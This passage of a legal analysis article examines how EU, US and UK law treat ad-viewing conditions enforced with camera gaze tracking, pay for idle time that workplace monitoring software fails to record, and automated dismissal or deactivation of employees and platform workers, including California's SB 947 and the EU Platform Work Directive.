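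Under the second part of the test, it matters whether people have an alternative, as it does for the EDPB. Someone who dislikes a game's ads, for example, can delete the game. The third part usually favours the company, because free access is a benefit that the FTC would have to weigh against the burden on people who had no good alternative. The FTC could most plausibly challenge an engagement condition on an essential service, but the test doesn't specify how many minutes would make the condition unfair.

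### Faces, and penalties for refusing

Illinois passed the best-known American biometric law in 2008. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must state in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, without proving any further harm. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation.

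The Illinois law requires a signed release but gives little weight to whether the person could have refused to sign. In employment, it defines a release as one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". The law may not cover gaze tracking at all. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that face data fall outside the law if they cannot identify anyone. A tracker can estimate where someone is looking without identifying them.

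Under Colorado rules in force since July 2025, a company may not refuse goods or services to a consumer who withholds consent to the use of a biometric identifier, unless the company needs the identifier to provide them. This resembles Article 7(4) of the GDPR but is firmer, since it bans the refusal instead of making it a reason to doubt the consent. It protects only biometric identifiers, while the GDPR covers all personal data.

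California bars businesses from penalising people for using their privacy rights, for example by denying service to someone who asked the company to delete or not sell their data. A business may still charge a different price if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the data. The protection covers only people who use a right the law gives them. California gives people no general right to stop a company from collecting data, so someone who refuses to be filmed before signing up may not be protected.

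### The addictive-design cases

American courts have acted sooner than legislators on addictive design, but only for young people. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that the judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July.

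The companies argued that federal law protects them from liability for what other people post. The woman's lawyers focused instead on features the companies had designed themselves, such as autoplay. A rule that withholds a service until someone has watched an ad is also the company's own design, so the same approach could help a future challenger get around the immunity.

A New Mexico jury had found Meta liable the day before. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) reports that the state won $375 million for consumer-protection violations. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). That is about three hours a day. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

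Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a "hard cap" on children's daily time and an end to push notifications during weekday school hours. A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

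These limits show that courts and states are willing to regulate how many hours people spend on a service. But they cap children's use, whereas an engagement condition requires adults to spend a minimum amount of time. An adult who watches ads to keep a phone working is not addicted to the ads and would stop at once if the phone worked without them.

### A phone company that restores service after the ads

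Suppose Clara misses a payment on a phone plan that costs €12 a month, and the company suspends her service. She can get it back only by paying or by watching 20 minutes of advertisements, with her front camera on, for every 24 hours of service. The ads pause whenever the software classifies her as looking away.

Over 30 days Clara would watch for ten hours to get €12 of service, which values her time at €1.20 an hour.

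In the EU, the company could not safely rely on Clara's consent to the camera, because she cannot afford the fee, the service matters a great deal to her, and there is no free version without filming. Its better argument is that the camera is necessary for the contract, since Clara agreed to watch ads instead of paying the fee and the camera checks that she does. But in the Meta case the Court of Justice required such processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. Having Clara press a button during each ad would be a cruder check but probably good enough, so the company would probably lose.

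Without the camera, the EU answer is much less certain. Under the current unfair practices directive, authorities must consider whether a trader exploited a serious misfortune that impairs the consumer's judgement, or put up disproportionate barriers to a contractual right. Clara's debt is a misfortune, but she may fully understand the offer and accept it because it is the best she has. The company would also have a serious argument that it was entitled to suspend her for not paying, and that banning the offer would leave her with no phone at all. That argument would be weaker if the company had suspended her sooner because it earned more from the ads.

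In the United States the result depends on the state and on what the camera records.

| What the company demands | EU | Colorado | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, with no camera | No specific rule; unfair practices law might apply | No specific rule; unfair practices law might apply | No specific rule; unfair practices law might apply |
| Ads, with a camera that follows her gaze | Probably unlawful without a free, camera-free option | Depends on whether the data could identify her | Biometric law may not apply |
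| Ads, with a camera that also matches her face | Very probably unlawful without such an option | Unlawful unless the match is necessary | Lawful with notice and a written release, with one doubt |

Illinois law forbids companies to "profit from" biometric identifiers, even if the person has signed a release. A company might violate this ban if an advertiser pays it extra for views verified by face matching, although courts have tended to read the ban narrowly.

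The FTC would have to meet a difficult test, and its jurisdiction is also limited. Congress exempted common carriers, which must carry traffic for anyone, and ordinary phone calls are a common-carrier service. An appeals court held in 2018 that the exemption covers only such services, so the FTC could challenge a condition on mobile data, which is not currently a common-carrier service. For calls, Clara would have to turn to the Federal Communications Commission, which can act against practices that are not "just and reasonable".

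### Whether the law treats attention as a price

EU telecoms law comes closest to treating attention as payment. The European Electronic Communications Code covers services that companies normally provide for remuneration. Under one of its recitals, this includes services that users can access only if they see advertisements. A phone company therefore can't avoid the Code by calling an ad-funded service free. But the recital only helps decide which services the Code covers and doesn't put a value on the user's time.

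The EU's Digital Content Directive defines a price as money or a digital representation of value, but it also protects consumers who provide personal data instead of paying. Its recitals exclude people who see ads only to get access to content, without having made a contract, unless a member state chooses to include them. Someone who provides data can therefore have more rights than someone who spends an hour watching ads. No US federal consumer law treats attention as a price either.

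If the law treated Clara's ten hours as a price, the company would have to state the monthly total before she agreed, and regulators could ask whether it was affordable for people on low incomes and whether the company demanded more from some customers than from others. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would bar personalised prices that are likely to harm customers the trader knows, with reasonable certainty, to be vulnerable. Unless lawmakers or courts extend the word "price" to attention, a company could charge every customer €12 and still use their data to work out how many minutes each would put up with.

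## What labour law says

Labour law sets a minimum wage for an hour of work, whereas consumer law puts no value on the ten hours Clara would spend watching ads each month. An employee who loses pay because software recorded them as idle may therefore be able to claim it back. The claim depends mainly on whether they were working, which cannot be established from an activity log alone.

In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) requires employers to pay at least $7.25 for each hour of work, and one and a half times the usual rate for hours beyond 40 a week. The Act's definition of "employ" includes "to suffer or permit to work". An employer therefore owes pay even for work it did not request, if it knew or had reason to believe the person was doing it.

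The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 785—Hours Worked* covers work done at home and by an employee who stays late to correct mistakes. Managers who don't want unrecorded work done must stop it, not just make a rule against it, and they "cannot sit back and accept the benefits without compensating for them". These principles apply even if there is an agreement not to pay for the time, so an employee who clicks "I agree" when the tracking software starts does not give up the right to be paid for time worked.

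### What Ben could claim

Ben, the contracts analyst, spent eight hours at work and was paid for five hours and 50 minutes. The software didn't record the time he spent on a printed contract, a conversation with a colleague and most of a phone call. His manager knew or should have known about all of this work, so it counts as hours worked. His 20 minutes of breaks count too, as explained below.

Ben may still have no federal claim. The FLSA guarantees the minimum wage, not the $30 an hour he agreed with his employer, and federal courts usually average pay over the week. His $175 a day is about $21.88 an hour, three times the federal minimum. In a 40-hour week, he would probably have to rely on his contract or on state law. California, for example, does not let employers count higher pay for other hours toward an unpaid one.

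His position improves if he works overtime. Suppose he adds an hour of typing each day, all of which the software records.

| | 40-hour week | 45-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Time the software credits | 29 h 10 min | 34 h 10 min |
| Pay Ben receives | $875 | $1,025 |
| Pay for all his hours, with overtime | $1,200 | $1,425 |
| Shortfall | $325 | $400 |
| Federal claim | Probably none | At least for the overtime |

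In the longer week, payroll records would show fewer than 35 hours and no overtime, although Ben worked five hours of overtime. Federal regulations also treat overtime as unpaid until the employee has received the ordinary rate for all the other hours. Courts disagree about whether employees can sue for that ordinary pay.

### Breaks of 20 minutes or less

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 785.18 Rest* counts breaks of between 5 and about 20 minutes as hours worked because they make people more efficient. The rule was still in force in August 2026. In *Secretary United States Department of Labor v. American Future Systems, Inc* (2017), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule to employees who logged off their computers.

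The company sold business publications by phone. In 2009 it ended its sales staff's two paid 15-minute breaks and let them log off whenever they liked. It paid them only for time logged on and for absences of less than 90 seconds. They were paid for just over five hours a day on average, at the federal minimum wage, so any unpaid break put them below the minimum. Someone who logged five hours and took three ten-minute breaks would have earned $36.25 for five and a half hours, or $6.59 an hour.

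The company argued that people who were free to leave the building were not working, and that courts should ask whether each break mainly benefited the employer or the employee. The judges replied that the policy made people choose between going to the bathroom and getting paid, and that deciding who benefited from each break would be unworkable. They held that employers must pay for all breaks of 20 minutes or less.

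The company's best argument was that staff could now take one 19-minute break after another. The court answered that an employer can discipline or dismiss someone who does this, but cannot withhold their pay. A children's charity defended the flexible policy because it helped parents get to appointments. The ruling doesn't prevent employers from letting parents do this, since a parent who leaves for two hours is off duty and the employer need not pay them for that time.

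The US Department of Labor's *Hours Worked Under the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA)* (2008) describes one exception. Employers need not pay for the extra time when an employee overstays an authorised break, provided they have clearly told the employee how long the break lasts, that overstaying is against the rules, and that they will punish it. Setting software to discard idle time does not by itself meet these conditions.

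Under the 20-minute rule, much of the argument about the accuracy of activity logs is unnecessary. If Ben's keyboard is silent for ten minutes in the middle of the day, he was either working or taking a short break, and the time counts as work either way. The employer needs to find out what he was doing only if the gap is longer than 20 minutes.

The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The regulation applies nationwide, but it is the Labor Department's interpretation of the Act, so another court could give it less weight.

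### Waiting for the next task

Some longer gaps count as work too. US law requires employers to pay people who are "engaged to wait", but not people who are "waiting to be engaged". In the regulations' examples, a firefighter who plays checkers between alarms and a factory worker who chats while someone repairs the machine are both working, because waiting is part of the job and they cannot use the time for their own purposes. A lorry driver who arrives at noon and has no duties until six is off duty.

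A warehouse worker whose scanner is unused because no goods have arrived is in the same position as the factory worker. So is a hotel cleaner waiting for software to assign the next room. In both cases the log would show idle time caused by the employer's own scheduling.

The US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (April 2024) applied these rules to monitoring software. The department told investigators that keystrokes, eye movements and browsing do not determine whether someone is working. It also warned about software that deducts time for a lunch break the employee skipped, and location trackers that don't count a builder's trip to collect tools as work.

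The US Department of Labor has since withdrawn that guidance because President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind it, according to the Department's *Field Assistance Bulletins*. The Department did not say that the analysis was wrong, and the regulations the analysis relied on remain. Employers therefore owe the same wages as before, but an employee no longer has an official document about keystroke tracking to show a manager.

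Employees who sue can recover their unpaid wages plus an equal amount in damages. Since June 2025, the Department has not sought that extra amount when it settles cases itself, so an employer that docks pay for idle time and settles with the Department may pay only the wages it already owed.

### When app time is working time

These rules protect employees, but most American app drivers work as independent contractors. Companies had sued over a 2024 rule on who counts as an employee, and the US Department of Labor's *FLSA Independent Contractor Misclassification Enforcement Guidance* (2025) told investigators to stop using it. Britain is the best place to look for a ruling on whether waiting for an app to offer a job counts as work.

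In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's London drivers were "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. An employment tribunal had found that they were working whenever they had the app on, were in the area where they could use it, and were willing to take trips. Uber argued that because drivers could ignore any request, they worked only while carrying passengers. Its fallback argument was that work began when a driver accepted a trip.

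The court agreed that drivers could turn down individual trips, but this did not decide the case, because people can have that freedom and still owe some minimum amount of work. The evidence that drivers owed such a minimum was Uber's own attention check, which logged out drivers who declined too many requests and kept them out for ten minutes. Uber said the check was only meant to catch people who had left their cars with the app on. The court asked why that would require a ten-minute lockout, and concluded that the tribunal could reasonably treat the lockout as a penalty for not accepting enough work.

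A platform that punishes people for ignoring offers therefore strengthens their claim to be paid while they wait. It is less clear how a court would treat DoorDash's approach, which lets couriers decline every offer but gives better ones to those who accept more.

Under the ruling, drivers who can wait for several companies at once may not be at any one company's disposal. The court had seen no evidence that London drivers could do so in 2016, when the tribunal heard the case. Rival apps have since arrived, which gives Uber a better argument.

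After the judgment, Uber began to guarantee its British drivers the minimum wage only for engaged time, which excludes waiting. At the 2026 adult minimum of £12.71 an hour, a driver who is online for nine hours and waits for three of them is guaranteed £76.26. If waiting counted, the guarantee would be £114.39.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A period of stand-by time according to a stand-by system* (2021) summarises two cases about on-call employees. One was a technician who looked after television transmitters in the Slovenian mountains and had to be able to return within an hour, and the other was a German firefighter who had to reach the town boundary within 20 minutes, in uniform. Under EU law, standby counts entirely as working time if the employer's constraints "objectively and very significantly" limit what employees can do with that time. National courts must consider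 how quickly someone has to respond, how often calls come, and any help the employer provides, such as an official car. They must ignore difficulties the employer did not create, such as a lack of leisure activities in the mountains.

In the earlier case *Matzak*, a firefighter on call at home had to respond within eight minutes, and the Court treated that time as work. *Does stand-by time count as working time?* (Zhan, 2021) explains that the 2021 judgments made such claims harder to win, because standby at home now counts in full only if the constraints are severe.

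A courier may have only seconds to accept an offer, far less time than any of these people, but one who can pause the app at any moment is freer than a firefighter on a fixed rota. The strongest claim would come from a courier who had booked a shift and would lose status by logging off. Even a successful claim might not bring any money, because the EU's Working Time Directive covers rest and maximum hours, not wages. A country may let employers pay less for standby than for active work, or nothing extra for it.

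### California's new laws

The American ruling on short breaks leaves employers free to dismiss people for taking too many. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that restrict how employers can use software to watch or dismiss people.

From 1 July 2027, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss employees. Such a system is software that uses techniques such as machine learning or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. The reviewer may look at the employee's finished work, personnel file and evaluations, or interview witnesses. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026)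 reproduces the final text.

The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice at the time of the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on software, confirm that a human reviewed the result and name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Each violation carries a penalty of $500.

The weakness is that the human may corroborate the score with the same data that produced it. A manager could therefore check Ben's low activity score against his keystroke log, find that they match and approve his dismissal. Duolingo's proctors had a similar problem, because their guidelines let them treat irregular typing as confirmation of an alert about typing. Ben could reply that a log that leaves out reading is incomplete, and the law forbids using incomplete results. That is a good argument, but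 no court has considered it yet.

SB 947 also doesn't require a good reason for dismissal. Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason that isn't specifically illegal, so Ben's employer could admit that he had worked hard and still dismiss him for typing too little.

The rules on human review and notice do not cover pay, so software can set Ben's bonus or dock his idle minutes without anyone checking. But a more general clause bars employers from using automated systems to violate any labour law. If docking a ten-minute gap breaks the rules on wages, it may break SB 947 as well. Ben would still have to show that an idle timer is an automated decision system. The definition excludes calculators and databases, and a simple timer might be closer to those than to machine learning.

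The other law signed that day, AB 1883, covers workplace surveillance. Its final text, also on GovBuddy, bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states or collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). Like the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work, it leaves unclear whether tracking attention is covered. It probably allows a camera that reports how long an employee looked at the screen, though it bans one that labels them "frustrated".

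The law's definition of a workplace surveillance tool includes "continuous incremental time-tracking tools", along with video and location tracking, but its ban covers only emotions and neural data. An employer may still record every keystroke in ten-minute segments. The final law also clearly permits the ordinary key fobs and security cameras that local government employers had worried about.

### How the California bill shrank

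SB 947 is much narrower than earlier proposals. In 2025 the legislature passed a similar bill, SB 7, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Legislature's *CA SB7* defined an employment-related decision broadly enough to include wages, schedules and productivity requirements. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), Newsom thought it was too burdensome to require employers to warn workers before using automated decision systems. SB 947 requires employers to notify workers only after using one.

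The later bill imposed fewer duties and covered fewer people. An earlier version defined a worker to include independent contractors, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 947*. In June 2026 the bill still covered "deactivation" decisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The enacted duties apply only to employees, so the state's main law on the subject does not protect Uber drivers, for whom removal by software is an everyday risk.

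### Quotas and deactivation

California has regulated warehouse quotas since 2022. Large warehouse employers must give workers a written description of any quota they could be punished for missing. They may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety law. Time spent following safety rules counts as productive. Workers who think a quota has stopped them taking breaks can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

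Unlike SB 947, these laws deal with the threshold itself. Suppose a worker must pack 100 boxes an hour, can pack 110 at full speed, and needs ten minutes for the bathroom and the walk there. The worker can then pack only about 92 boxes, so the employer may not enforce the quota. But the laws set no general maximum speed, so an employer that allows for breaks can still demand a pace that many people would struggle to keep up.

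Some cities protect app workers from unfair removal. Seattle's law, in force since January 2025, covers delivery and other app-based workers. It generally requires companies to give 14 days' notice, provide the records behind the decision and have a human review it. Companies may not remove people for declining offers or for a low average customer rating. The law goes further than SB 947 because it bans some reasons for removal as well as requiring a fair procedure. Similar laws in New York City have faced the legal challenges described earlier.

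A survey of platform workers in Texas suggests why appeals matter. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of them had lost access to an account at least once, and that the companies later cleared nearly half of these workers of wrongdoing, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed. Human Rights Watch, which ran the survey, campaigns for stronger protection, and people who have lost an account may be more likely to answer. Still, companies have little reason to clear someone who did something wrong, so many of the removals were probably mistakes.

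### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Under the directive, they count as employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly treat one in five of these workers as self-employed.

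Its rules on software protect self-employed people too. Platforms must disclose how automated systems monitor and assess workers, and only a human may decide to suspend or remove a worker. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. They may not identify someone by searching a database of faces, but they may compare a selfie with the same person's stored photo, so Uber's selfie checks can continue.

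Pa Edrissa Manjang, the courier who lost his Uber Eats account over "continued mismatches", would have had much clearer rights under these rules. The directive covers waiting time in less detail. If a courier is found to be an employee, national law decides whether unpaid time between orders counts towards the minimum wage.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Around ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

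The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it. The Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow and the fines go to the EU. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in protecting whistleblowers.

Workers can use existing law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to remove drivers. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders worse access to shifts after they missed earlier ones, even if they had been ill or on strike. The software recorded only that the rider had not turned up, so it could not distinguish a striker from someone who had forgotten the shift.

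Britain has no equivalent of the directive. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to make employers consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. The government left this duty out of the Employment Rights Act 2025 and deferred it to consultation. The duty would let staff challenge a threshold before anyone lost pay, but only if their representatives were strong enough to negotiate.

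### Employers' objections and unions' replies

It is reasonable to worry about paperwork, since an employer might use software for dozens of harmless purposes, such as drawing up a rota, and workers would soon stop reading notices about each one. But that does not justify leaving pay out of the rules on human review. An employer that already has to keep accurate records of hours could have someone check a deduction before it reaches the payslip.

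The Third Circuit's ruling and SB 947 both let employers act on real misconduct, a power they also fear losing. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, recommends that they list every tool that scores or flags workers, train someone to check the results and document each review. None of these steps would prevent an employer from dismissing someone who was running a bot. In the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's sponsors likewise describe it as human oversight to prevent abuses, not a ban on the technology.

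*Bossware Comes to California*, a paper by unions and campaigners, calls for a right to appeal. SB 947 falls short of that because it gives employees only a notice, a contact and a description. An employee who finds a mistake can point it out, but the employer doesn't have to hold a hearing. The main weakness of replacing advance notice with notice afterwards is that the employee has already lost their job by then.

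Unions in Europe worry that governments will use the new directive to weaken existing labour laws, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports their warning that some countries plan to do so. The law does not require employees to work fixed shifts, although platforms argue that employment would mean this and that many people choose platform work because they can log on when they like. *Uber v Aslam* gave drivers the minimum wage and left them free to choose when to work. However, a company that has to pay for waiting time would have good reason to limit how many people can log on at once, as New York's lockouts showed.

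### Who is left out

| Person | Pay for time the software missed | Removal or dismissal based on software |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly employee in California | State and federal wage law | Human check and notice from July 2027 |
| Hourly employee in a state with no such law | Federal minimum wage and overtime, plus any state wage law | No specific rule |
| App driver in California | Guaranteed minimum for engaged time only | The company's own appeals process |
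| Platform worker in Italy or Slovakia | Depends on employment status | A human must decide and give reasons |
| Platform worker in Germany | Depends on employment status | Data protection law, until Germany acts |
| Independent freelancer on Upwork, in the US | The contract and Upwork's rules | The contract and Upwork's rules |

Labour law protects people least when their legal employer is hard to identify. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes the use of subcontractors in German food delivery. A rider may get every instruction from a platform's app while a small intermediary pays the wages. The presumption of employment helps such a rider less, because the rider may already be an employee of the intermediary, which doesn't control the app. Germany's upper house has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that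 a ban on subcontracted labour would help.

American freelancers may have many clients and no employer, so if an Upwork client disputes three hours of a designer's sketching, no wage regulator will ask whether the designer was "suffered or permitted" to work. The International Labour Organization adopted its first treaty on platform work in 2026. The treaty could eventually set a minimum standard across countries, but it binds only governments that ratify it.
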